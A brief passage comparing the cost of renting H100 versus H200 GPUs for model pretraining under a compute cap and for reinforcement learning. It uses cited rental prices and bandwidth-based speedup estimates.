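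A developer pretraining a model under the cap can avoid this premium by renting H100s, because they match the H200's arithmetic speed and pretraining is mostly compute-bound. At EconoTimes' prices, 700,000 GPU-hours would cost $2.1 million on H100s and $4.8 million on H200s. The H200 can be worth the extra money for reinforcement learning. If generation takes 70 percent of the time on an H100 and is limited by bandwidth, an H200 finishes the same work in 79 percent of the time. That would justify Nebius's 20 percent premium, but not EconoTimes' H200 price, which is more than twice its H100 price.
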